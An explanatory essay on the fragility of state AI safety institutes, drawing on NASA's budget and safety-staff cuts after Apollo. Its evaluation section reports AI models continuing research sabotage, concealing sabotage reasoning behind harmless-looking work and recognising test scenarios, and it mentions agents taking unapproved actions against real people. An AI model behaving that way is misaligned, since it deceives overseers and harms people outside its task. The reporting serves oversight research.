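# What happens to state AI safety capacity when race-driven political urgency fades

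## What state AI safety bodies do and where their political support comes from

A state AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models or researches their risks. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023 and is now called CAISSI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with bodies like AISI, including France and Japan.

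One reason governments support these bodies is the belief that their country must beat or catch up with a rival, usually China. Race-driven urgency is political support based on this belief. It can fade, as it did for some American agencies after the Moon landings and after the Cold War. How much an AI safety body would then lose depends on what it needs to work and how much of its support came from the race.

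### One evaluation from start to finish

Much of AISI's work is pre-deployment evaluation, testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or failures before its release. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes one such test of current models. AI companies now use their own models to help with research, including research meant to make later models safe. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could leave those later models less safe, and the damage might be hard to spot.

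Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, works with AISI by agreement and gave it pre-release snapshots (versions saved before launch) of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI tested these alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The testers then wrote 297 scenarios in which the model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without human intervention. The scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it threatened the continued operation of the model under test. AISI also built a harder variant, in which a separate model produced records of sabotage attempts in progress. The testers cut each record off partway, and the model under test had to carry on from there. It could flag and repair the problem, or continue the sabotage.

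Other language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed the grading. The automatic graders reported a few cases of spontaneous sabotage, but the staff who read those cases attributed them to grading errors, which left no cases of a model starting sabotage unprompted. In the harder variant, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning while handing over work that looked harmless, compared with 5–8% for the two comparison models.

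AISI warned that the models may have behaved better because they recognised they were being tested. When asked, all of them could reliably tell its scenarios from real use.

AISI then published a summary and a full report with transcripts. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI also shares its evaluation findings with AI companies, national security partners and counterpart bodies abroad, and the findings help companies decide how to deploy a model. AISI does not license anything, and the deployment decision stays with the company.

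A state AI safety body that was run down would also lose continuity between tests that build on each other. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of testing that covered four models, one of them a pre-release snapshot. Models in earlier rounds often refused to help with safety research, but by April 2026 refusals had almost vanished in the two newest models. AISI could see the change because it had kept the same line of testing going. Its cyber tests can also go wrong, so a government could not safely give them to whoever happened to be free. For these tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, took sustained and unapproved action against real people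 and organisations.

### Two bodies and their names

The British body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It set out to give governments evidence about the safety of the most advanced models, and within a few months it was testing models before their release. AISI records that it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the same initials.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in the same year, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. On 29 September 2026 Trump declared "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) traces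 the rebranding to worry in Washington and Silicon Valley about a public backlash. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

Whether a state body has "Safety" in its name is a poor guide to what it can do. The British and American institutes both dropped the word, but their work changed less than their names. In late 2024, before the name changes, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after the changes, they jointly assessed the hacking skills of a Chinese model.

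### What capacity consists of

A body's capacity, meaning what it can do, depends on money, expert staff, legal authority, access to the AI systems it tests, and regular demand for its work.

In the sabotage evaluation, funding covered computing and salaries, while staff designed the scenarios and caught the graders' mistakes. Funding does not guarantee staff, because people with these skills can earn more at the companies whose models they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay.

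Legal authority is the power to require something, such as a copy of a model or a delay to its release. Access means having the model and enough time and information to test it properly. The two often go together in older kinds of regulation, but not in AI, where AISI has had early access to some of the world's most capable models without any legal power to demand it.

The least obvious thing a state AI safety body needs is regular demand, meaning someone who will need its results again next year. The American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it. If that practice takes hold, every purchase will create a reason to test. By contrast, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham,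 asked AISI on 30 November 2026 to publish a letter that day on the growing risks of AI. The request is a sign of AISI's high standing, but the next prime minister has no obligation to make one.

These parts can fail one at a time, as one did in autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account. In the meantime, AISI kept its budget, staff and name, and published research on 28 September and 1 October. Someone who followed only its website might not have noticed that it had temporarily lost the access its testing most depended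 on.

The American case is slower and less clear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a centre with a small budget and no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. According to two former government officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre still releases some work, including a draft guide on evaluation practices that NIST lists as open for public comment until 22 February 2027. But a testing body that doesn't publish its results is much less useful to outsiders, whatever its legal status.

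All this happened while rivalry with China was a strong theme in American politics, so a fading race would be only one of several ways for such a body to lose capacity. Even if a body survived a change of political mood, someone would have to check the five parts separately to tell whether it had kept its capacity.

### Rivalry, fear of harm and hope of gain

Political support for testing AI comes from three sources, and official statements show how differently they work.

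Some of the American centre's duties assume rivalry with another state. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of assessing "U.S. and adversary SI systems" ("SI" is super intelligence) and of working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". In line with these duties, the centre evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI in 2026, partly to establish how far they were behind American ones. If officials stopped caring about this gap, they would have much less use for measuring it, even if the models were no safer.

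Political support for state AI safety bodies can also come from fear of harm. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and warned of systems that could build their successors without human control. He named no rival and asked nations to come together. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would make little sense if he saw it as an asset in a race. Politicians with this motive want a safety body to look for dangerous behaviour in any model, wherever it comes from.

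The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed in June, puts the hope of economic gain first. It opens by crediting the administration with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI". People who want growth can have good reason to back testing, because businesses and agencies adopt a product more readily if they trust it, but they have equally good reason to keep testing short. An earlier draft would have asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, but the signed version asks for a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

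Politicians mix these reasons together. Burnham's statement also promised good jobs and growth, and Lutnick's 2025 announcement of CAISI cited "economic and national security" together. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful American stance in the June order and in a security memorandum that followed within days, though faster AI adoption is also a stated aim of both. Nobody can tell from a budget line how much of the funding is due to rivalry.

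These three sources of support are still worth distinguishing because they would weaken for different reasons. Rivalry loses its force when one side wins, collapses or makes a deal. Fear of harm tends to fade after quiet years and return after an accident. Economic hope could fade in a market crash, or become a reason to oppose the testers if companies blamed them for delays. On this reading, the American centre has more to lose from an easing of the race than AISI does, because some of its duties concern adversaries. This is an inference from the two governments' rhetoric, which can change faster than their budgets.

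### What Downs expected attention to leave behind

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of how public concern rises and falls. His 1972 essay about the environment, *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may alarm experts or campaigners, but the public pays little attention. Downs remarked that conditions are often worse at this point than later, when the problem is widely discussed. The second stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. One or more dramatic events alert the public, and people believe the country can solve the problem if it tries hard enough. In the third stage, people slowly realise that solving it would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Intense interest declines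 in the fourth stage, as some people grow discouraged, others push the subject away because they find it threatening, and many get bored. Meanwhile, another issue is usually entering the discovery stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives less attention for a long period, with occasional renewed interest.

Downs held that the institutions, programmes and policies governments create while public interest is high almost always persist after attention moves elsewhere, and often continue to have some effect. An issue that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has never discovered.

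Downs's claim is encouraging for AI safety bodies, but it is mainly about whether an agency survives, and an agency can survive without the money to achieve its aims. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency at the centre of President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as a public issue. He conceded that its programmes had far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would need. Within three years Congress had replaced the office with a successor, and in 1981 it abolished the successor too.

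Downs's cycle also may not fit race-driven urgency well. He was writing about domestic problems and a public that loses interest. Officials and legislators feel race-driven urgency as much as voters do, and it can end abruptly, through victory or a treaty, without the public losing interest. Downs also thought that the problems most likely to go through the full cycle were ones that hurt a minority while most people were comfortable. Worries about AI reach well beyond a minority. Lawler describes career anxiety among younger workers and coalitions from both parties against data centres. Public fear of AI might therefore outlast the race's political force, or the two might fade together.

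Political urgency about AI has not yet faded. Concern is high in December 2026, with anxiety growing among the American public and a British prime minister speaking of a "dangerous tipping point". Apollo and the Cold War are the comparison cases because in both, competition with the Soviet Union gave American technical agencies much of their political support, and many of the agencies continued after that competition weakened. Enough time has passed to follow their money, staff and authority over the following decades, which is not yet possible for a body founded in 2023.

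## How NASA lost money and staff after Apollo

Congress set up NASA, the American space agency, in 1958. Three years later President Kennedy gave it the goal of putting a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, which made it a mission agency, a public body built to reach a stated goal. It reached the goal on 20 July 1969. By then its budget had been falling for four years, although people often assume the money ran out because America had won the race.

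### The peak came in 1965

The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists NASA's budget authority, the money Congress allowed it to commit each year. A companion table, *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*, adjusts the amounts for inflation, using 1998 dollars. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1969 ended three weeks before the first Moon landing.

| Fiscal year | Current dollars (millions) | 1998 dollars (millions) |
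|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | 4,545 |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 8,481 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 16,875 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 23,159 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 23,518 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 22,800 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 21,388 |
| 1968 | 4,587 | 19,154 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 16,053 |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 14,431 |
| 1971 | 3,311 | 12,116 |
| 1972 | 3,307 | 11,510 |
| 1973 | 3,406 | 11,315 |
| 1974 | 3,037 | 9,664 |
| 1975 | 3,229 | 9,582 |

NASA's best year was fiscal 1965, with $5.25 billion. By fiscal 1975 it had $3.23 billion, which looks like a fall of 38%, but prices had risen a great deal in between. To compare the two years, multiply each amount by its inflation factor, which is 4.4796 for 1965 and 2.9674 for 1975:

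5,250 × 4.4796 = 23,518

3,229 × 2.9674 = 9,582

NASA lost 59% of its buying power in ten years. It had already lost 32% by fiscal 1969, so more than half of the decade's fall came before anyone had walked on the Moon. In 1998 dollars, the budget kept falling every year until 1977.

NASA's share of federal spending rose and fell even more steeply. It rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.31% in 1965, according to figures compiled by The Guardian. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) puts the peak at 4.7% in 1966 and the 1972 share at 1.5%. The share peaked a year after the budget because NASA spends money some time after Congress grants it. NASA's payments peaked at $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*.

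Most of the cutting happened before Congress saw the budget. The White House requested $5.7 billion for NASA in fiscal 1964 but only $3.3 billion in fiscal 1971. Congress cut the fiscal 1968 request by about a tenth and the 1969 request by nearly as much, but it passed the 1970 and 1971 requests almost unchanged. The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, made many of the earlier cuts. It had three or four people to examine a request of $4 billion to $6 billion, so it focused on a few large programmes. Its first big success came in January 1965, when NASA agreed under pressure to stop requesting money for a hydrogen engine, a nuclear power system and a giant solid-fuel motor. Levine notes that the Bureau may sometimes have cut a request to pre-empt cuts by Congress, so the request figures probably understate Congress's influence.

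### Why the cuts started early

There is good evidence that Kennedy paid for Apollo because of the race. On 21 November 1962 he met James Webb, NASA's administrator, in the Cabinet Room and secretly recorded the conversation. They argued about an extra $400 million that Brainerd Holmes, NASA's head of human spaceflight, wanted in order to bring the landing forward from 1967 to 1966. Webb and his two most senior colleagues opposed the request, according to notes that one of them, Robert Seamans, wrote for *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*.

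Kennedy wanted NASA to concentrate on the landing instead of spreading money across the whole space programme. The JFK Library (2001) describes his priority as reaching the Moon before the Soviet Union. That fits his remark "I am not that interested in space", which Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* traces to this meeting. By September 1963 he was uneasy about the landing too. In a second recording, which the JFK Library (2011) released, he asked Webb why they should spend "that kind of dough" on it and said it would look like a stunt without a military use.

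A president who thinks this way is paying for one event, so his support should last only until it happens. This is roughly what happened to Apollo. The race protected the Moon landing until it took place, but it did much less for the rest of NASA. From 1967 the agency cut basic research and robotic missions to protect the landing. An appropriations act that autumn eliminated Voyager, a planned robotic programme to explore the planets, and NASA later moved money into Apollo from Apollo Applications, the project meant to follow it. After the landing, Apollo lost its protection too, and in 1970 NASA cancelled two of the remaining Moon flights under pressure from the White House budget office.

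A loss of public interest cannot explain the early cuts, because the public was never very enthusiastic. In most Gallup polls from the 1960s, fewer than half of Americans thought the Moon landing was worth the cost. *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon* reports that support for human exploration of the Moon rose above 50% only once during Apollo, in October 1965. People often put spaceflight near the top of the programmes they would cut. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) traces the belief in a golden age of public support to anecdote.

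Public boredom does not explain the timing of the cuts either. In Scientific American's *Apollo 8*, public affairs professor Howard McCurdy says the share of Americans who wanted the government to "do more" in space peaked in late 1968. Even then it only matched the share who wanted it to "do less", at about 30% each, and the budget had already been falling for three years. Downs's cycle describes this poorly. Weak public support made the cuts politically easy, but something else determined when they happened.

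The war in Vietnam and President Johnson's social programmes fit the timing better. By 1965 Congress had passed the most important of those programmes, and the war was taking a growing part of the budget. Examiners at the Bureau of the Budget began asking NASA for alternatives to its existing projects, which they had seldom done before. In 1966 Johnson complained to Webb that NASA could have helped him by spending less the year before but had not.

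Levine accepts that Johnson and his successor, Richard Nixon, meant to cut space spending to save social programmes, but he doubts that one budget fell because the other rose. He argues that if it had, NASA's budget should have started growing again once domestic spending levelled off, and it did not. This test is too strict, because a cut can outlast the reason for it. An agency that has let its contractors go and has no approved project is in a poor position to ask for the money back.

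Much of the early fall in NASA's budget came about because the agency had finished buying what it needed. The foreword to *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) attributes the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's shift from development and procurement into operation. Human spaceflight took 71% of NASA's spending in 1966, so the whole budget was bound to drop when that shift came. Buildings were a small part of the fall, since developing the rockets and spacecraft had cost far more. Construction and equipment for research facilities never took more than 14% of spending, so stopping it completely after the peak year would have cut the budget by at most 14%, less than half of the real fall by fiscal 1969.

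Finishing a project shrinks an agency only if no new project replaces it. Levine largely blames NASA's leaders, who never gave Congress an official plan for what to do after Apollo. They also kept changing their reasons for the programme, from prestige to beating the Russians to benefiting all mankind. NASA then lost some of Congress's trust after a fire killed three astronauts in early 1967.

Webb gave his side in the foreword to Levine's book, recalling that NASA's strongest supporters had warned that any sign of a large and expensive programme after Apollo would lose NASA the margin of support it needed to finish Apollo. If he was right, the race gave NASA a reason to exist until the landing but made it dangerous to look for another one before then. NASA finally offered a plan in 1969, and the outcome suggests that an earlier one might not have saved much.

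A state AI safety body has one advantage over NASA, because every new model needs testing, while NASA could finish building its rocket. It could still face Webb's difficulty if its main job were to measure a rival's progress, because its staff would have little reason to build support for anything else while the race lasted.

### How the cuts reached people

The first job losses after the Apollo buildup were among contractors. From 1962 to 1968 NASA paid more than 90% of its yearly spending to contractors, according to Gawdiak and Fedor (1994), in *NASA Historical Data Book, Volume IV*, so most of the people who worked on Apollo were never on its own staff. Employment on NASA work fell by more than 100,000 between the beginning of 1966 and October 1967. Nearly all of these losses must have been among contractors, because NASA's own workforce did not reach its peak of 34,126 until July 1967.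 NASA could shrink the contractor workforce by letting work run out, without dismissing its own employees. Around the start of 1968 its managers also required support contractors to lose staff at least twice as fast as the government side did.

The cuts reached NASA's civil servants in fiscal 1968. Levine gives headcounts for each centre, though the 1970 figures are NASA's plans as of August 1969.

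| | July 1967 | June 1968 | June 1969 | June 1970 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA | 34,126 | 32,471 | 31,733 | 31,500 |
| Marshall (rockets) | 7,272 | 6,440 | 6,149 | 5,851 |
| Langley (research) | 4,251 | 4,037 | 3,912 | 3,849 |
| Electronics Research Center | 738 | 794 | 802 | 900 |

NASA's staff totals understate the loss because they include jobs converted from contract work. In October 1967 the federal Civil Service Commission ruled that some contractors at the Goddard centre in Maryland were illegally doing the regular work of government employees, and NASA agreed to turn 810 of their jobs into civil service posts. Without those posts, NASA had about 3,000 fewer staff in June 1969 than two years earlier. By Gawdiak and Fedor's count, it lost almost 10,000 more over the following decade, about a third of its 1969 workforce.

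In September 1966 an internal NASA task force warned that the Marshall centre in Alabama would have more people than work as Apollo wound down. It recommended relying on normal departures and moving work between centres, with dismissals as a last resort. But Wernher von Braun, who ran Marshall, expected its staff numbers to stay constant until Apollo ended because contractors had already scheduled their own cuts, according to *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a history of the centre.

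At the end of October 1967, Marshall learned that it had to cut 700 people. It used a reduction in force, the US government's formal procedure for laying off civil servants, which lets an employee whose job is eliminated "bump" someone with less standing, generally someone with fewer years of service, and take that person's job. The second employee may then bump a third. At Marshall, each move usually led to three or four job changes, and officials built a computer model to work out how to reach the required total while losing the people they considered least qualified.

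A union challenged Marshall's layoffs in court and won an injunction. By the time the courts lifted it in April 1968, Marshall could no longer carry out the careful reduction it had planned. Turnover among research and development staff was three times as high as a year earlier, and many of those who left were young scientists and engineers whom Marshall had not dismissed. Levine suggests that some of them found work at the Army's arsenal nearby. Managers who had kept a job by displacing other employees ended up working alongside people they used to supervise. Von Braun thought the worst damage was to teams that had taken years to form.

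Hiring fell sharply as well. Across NASA, managers replaced half of the people who left in fiscal 1968 and about two in five the year after. At Langley they replaced one in five, and at Marshall one in fourteen. NASA hired 925 college students in fiscal 1966 and fewer than 200 four years later. The average age of the staff rose, which Levine thought made the newest university research less likely to reach NASA's laboratories.

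While NASA was preparing its fiscal 1970 budget, the number of posts it expected to abolish kept rising, from 370 to 452, then 552 and finally 1,052. An internal report from the centre in Houston described a reduction in force as a symbol to every employee that the agency had serious problems, and said the layoffs had only reinforced existing uncertainty. Because its staff could take better-paid jobs elsewhere, an AI testing body could lose many of its best people to a hiring freeze and a few months of doubt before it dismissed anyone.

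Only one of NASA's ten field centres closed. The Electronics Research Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had been growing while almost every other centre shrank, and in August 1969 NASA still planned to expand it to 900 people. Before the end of the year Thomas Paine, Webb's successor, announced that it would close, while builders were still working on its $60 million complex. Levine attributes the closure to the Bureau of the Budget. The centre shut on 30 June 1970, and the Department of Transportation took over the buildings.

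### The plan for Mars and what came of it

Paine wanted to replace the finished goal with a larger one. In February 1969 President Nixon appointed a Space Task Group to plan the next decade in space. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it, and the other members were Paine, new Air Force Secretary Robert Seamans and Nixon's science adviser. The group reported in September, two months after the landing, and offered three programmes.

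The most ambitious of the three plans would have put astronauts on Mars by the mid-1980s, a station in orbit around the Moon and a base for fifty people in orbit around the Earth. It would have raised NASA's annual budget from about $4 billion to between $8 billion and $10 billion by 1980. The second plan scheduled the Mars landing for 1986 and limited the annual budget to $8 billion. The third began with a space station and a reusable shuttle to supply it, and set no date for Mars. It would have cost $5.7 billion a year by 1976 if NASA built both at once, or $4 billion to $5 billion if it built one after the other.

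The report had little support outside NASA's human spaceflight offices. Gallup found that 39% of Americans favoured trying to land on Mars and 53% opposed it. Some of NASA's own scientific advisers offered to resign when they learned the report's contents, because they thought the agency was sacrificing good robotic missions to engineering spectacle. The group also had no power to commit money. In March 1970 Nixon endorsed the cheapest option in a message that did not mention a Mars landing.

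Even the cheapest option cost more than Nixon and Congress would pay. NASA's budget for fiscal 1976 was $3.55 billion, below the lowest figure in the plan, and inflation had made each dollar worth much less than in 1969. In May 1973, four years late, NASA launched Skylab, a small orbital workshop that grew out of Apollo Applications. Nixon approved only one item on the Space Task Group's list, the Shuttle, in January 1972, and in a smaller and cheaper form than NASA had wanted.

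The Shuttle had lost its original purpose by then. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA during the planning, had seen it as a cheap way to carry people and supplies to a space station, but nobody had approved the station. Still, the Shuttle was the only item on the list that was supposed to save money, since a reusable vehicle should make later missions cheaper. It would also keep astronauts flying. NASA had suspended production of its Saturn rockets in 1967, and the last Apollo crew went to the Moon in December 1972, so without a new vehicle American human spaceflight would have ended once the leftover hardware ran out. The promised savings and continued human spaceflight were probably the Shuttle's main political advantages while budgets were shrinking. NASA's budget kept falling after the Shuttle was approved, losing another 17% of its real value between fiscal 1972 and fiscal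 1975. The Shuttle's later history, including two fatal accidents, is relevant to the question of how tight budgets affect safety staff.

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soyuz from the Soviet Union, NASA's old rival, and the crews visited each other and carried out joint experiments. The Apollo–Soyuz Test Project gave astronauts a mission in the gap before the Shuttle, using a type of Saturn rocket that NASA no longer made. NASA's budget still fell. In 1998 dollars, it went from $9.66 billion in fiscal 1974 to $9.58 billion in 1975, $9.55 billion in 1976 and $9.28 billion in 1977. It might have fallen faster without the project, but cooperation did not replace rivalry as a reason to spend on the scale of the 1960s.

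### What stayed open

NASA lost about a third of its staff but kept nearly all of its sites. Gawdiak and Fedor call the lack of any significant change the most remarkable thing about the field centres in the agency's second decade. NASA had about 142,000 acres of land in 1968 and just over 136,000 in 1978. After the Electronics Research Center closed, a Mississippi test site that NASA had earlier put on standby became a centre, which brought the number back to ten.

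Several NASA centres were hard to close, partly because they could do more than one job. NASA had inherited Langley, Ames and Lewis from an older aeronautics agency, and their wind tunnels were useful for aircraft as well as spacecraft. Lewis moved people from rocket propulsion to aeronautics after the cuts of 1967 and 1968. Marshall was more vulnerable because many of its facilities served particular programmes, but it had already begun to build a solar telescope for Skylab. The military and the Federal Aviation Agency also relied on NASA's research, so closing a laboratory would have upset people outside the space programme.

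Internal politics protected the centres too. A plan to match them to the smaller budget would have helped some at the expense of others, and Levine found that no senior official dared to discuss such a plan in public in 1968 and 1969. Some centres would not tell headquarters how many people they could spare, for fear of losing them. NASA instead cut staff at nearly every centre. By 1969 managers at Ames, in California, were protesting that their centre was too small to bear a proportionate share of the cuts.

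Keeping its sites left NASA less money for research and development. Congress gave it almost $3.4 billion for this work in 1969 and $2.2 billion in 1974, a cut of about 35% before adjusting for inflation, while NASA's total budget fell by 24%. Administration took a growing share of the remaining budget. The equivalent for an AI safety body would be keeping its offices and name while running fewer tests.

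NASA's legal powers held up better than its budget. The dispute over the Marshall layoffs lasted until October 1978, when the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that read the agency's founding act broadly and upheld its freedom to hire contractors. Some of its science also did well, with probes reaching Jupiter, Mercury and Mars in the 1970s. Scientists and engineers also made up a larger share of the staff than before.

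NASA also found new users for its work. From 1972 its Earth Resources Technology Satellite collected data on crops, water supplies, pollution and forest fires. A growing share of the satellites NASA launched did research for other government agencies, private companies and foreign governments. These users had reason to keep asking for information about the Earth whatever the Soviet Union did in space.

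## What happens to safety and testing staff when budgets fall

NASA lost about a third of its workforce in the decade after 1969. Between 1970 and 1985, it cut its quality assurance staff, who check that hardware matches its design, by 70% overall and by 87% at Marshall, its rocket centre in Alabama. Both figures come from a statement citing NASA's own data at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 101st Congress (1989–90). If the 70% figure is right, quality assurance staff's share of NASA's workforce fell by more than half over those 15 years.

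### Why checking is easy to cut

Inspectors' work is easy to overlook because an inspection that finds nothing wrong produces little to show, and a fault caught early never causes an accident. Their salaries, however, appear in every budget, so managers tend to count inspection as overhead, along with offices and accounting. Dismissing technicians delays a launch within weeks and draws complaints, while dismissing inspectors may even speed it up.

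A run of successes makes the case for inspectors look even weaker, although a short run proves very little. NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights. If every flight had the same chance, p, of destroying the vehicle, the chance of four safe flights would be (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. The Shuttle had completed 24 safe flights by January 1986. For that record, the same calculation gives a limit of about 12%, so it was still consistent with losing an average of one Shuttle every ten flights.

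Between accidents, the best evidence of danger comes from near misses, which staff have to collect and compare. An agency that cuts these staff will probably record fewer problems, and a manager who sees the shorter list may conclude that the cut did no harm. AISI could face a similar problem. Its 2026 sabotage tests found no model that started sabotage unprompted, and a budget official might take that useful result as a reason to stop testing.

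Safety and testing staff can also lose their jobs because there is less to check. Marshall was finishing its work on the Saturn rockets around 1970, so it would have needed fewer inspectors whatever its managers thought of inspection. The 87% figure doesn't distinguish between a smaller workload and neglect. Comparing the number of staff with their workload would be a fairer test.

### Challenger

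On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

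NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, with a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on this work for the Shuttle and another spent 10%, which together made about a third of a full-time job. The Johnson centre in Houston had many more safety engineers but lacked expertise in the hardware that Marshall managed, including the boosters. Marshall's own safety workforce was shrinking while more frequent Shuttle flights increased the amount of work, so the end of the Saturn programme cannot explain this later loss. The Rogers Commission did not give a headcount for Marshall, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

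The Commission thought NASA had cut back its safety offices because it considered the Shuttle "operational". Several offices lost staff or were reorganised after NASA adopted that label, apparently because managers believed routine flights needed less checking. The Commission called this reasoning faulty. More flights meant more anomalies to track and less time to understand each one before the next launch.

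The O-rings show what kind of work went undone. In its first nine flights, the Shuttle had one O-ring problem in the main booster joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, gas leaked past the rings or eroded them on more than half the missions. Meanwhile, NASA had raised the pressure in a leak test from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, which sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. It had also stopped inspecting the O-rings at the Kennedy launch centre. Nobody plotted the problems against these changes. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Commission that if his staff had assembled the data properly, they would have seen something that "just jumps off the page at you".

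NASA had also weakened its channels for safety warnings. In 1983 it dropped a rule that required the centres to report flight safety problems and trends to the Shuttle's programme managers in Houston. Johnson's director of safety had proposed the change, and later explained that the old requirements had not been productive for the operational phase. Marshall wrote monthly problem reports throughout 1984 and 1985 but sent none to those managers. A separate crew safety panel had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had lapsed by 1981, because NASA had expected to need it only while designing and testing the vehicle.

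More staff might not have been enough. The safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was established by law shortly after the Apollo fire of 1967, and that legal status kept it operating until at least 1986, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever looked into the design of the booster joint.

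On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. Company executives and Marshall managers overruled them on a conference call that nobody had invited a safety representative to. The Commission also blamed the pressure of an accelerating flight schedule. It concluded that a properly staffed and supported safety organisation "might well have avoided" the faults behind the decision to launch. A larger staff would probably have spotted the trend in 1984 or 1985, when there was time to redesign the joint, but it is much less clear whether it would have won an argument the night before launch.

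### Columbia

After the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a new safety office under an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of the agency. This dealt with part of the independence problem, but funding then began to fall again.

NASA cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick's FlightGlobal report on the findings of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. In the mid-1990s Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the programme's needs exceeded its expected budgets by at least 10% for every year from 1996 to 2000. GAO's *Space Shuttle* records that managers were worried about finding the further savings. In 1996 NASA handed most of the Shuttle's daily operation to a private company, United Space Alliance. NASA's engineers then watched less of the work directly and relied more on reviewing the contractor's performance.

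The 40% figure covers everyone who worked on the Shuttle, so it doesn't show whether safety and testing staff lost more than others. The transfer to a contractor makes any headcount harder to interpret, because a government can lose much of its ability to check work even if the total number of workers stays the same. It keeps the right to inspect, but fewer of its own staff know the hardware well enough to ask difficult questions.

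Some evidence of strain dates from before the accident, so it is less likely to be coloured by hindsight. Government Executive's *The Few, the Tired* (2001) cites four independent reports from the previous year, which found that NASA employees sometimes departed from standard processes, omitted some safety measures and lacked some basic job skills. A quarter of experienced staff would reach retirement age in 2005, and NASA had too few people qualified to manage its projects.

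Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated the foam as a signal that NASA had missed, as it had missed the O-rings. NASA had created a safety office after Challenger, but more than sixteen years later one board member, Major General John Barry, told reporters there was "still evidence of a silent safety program", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

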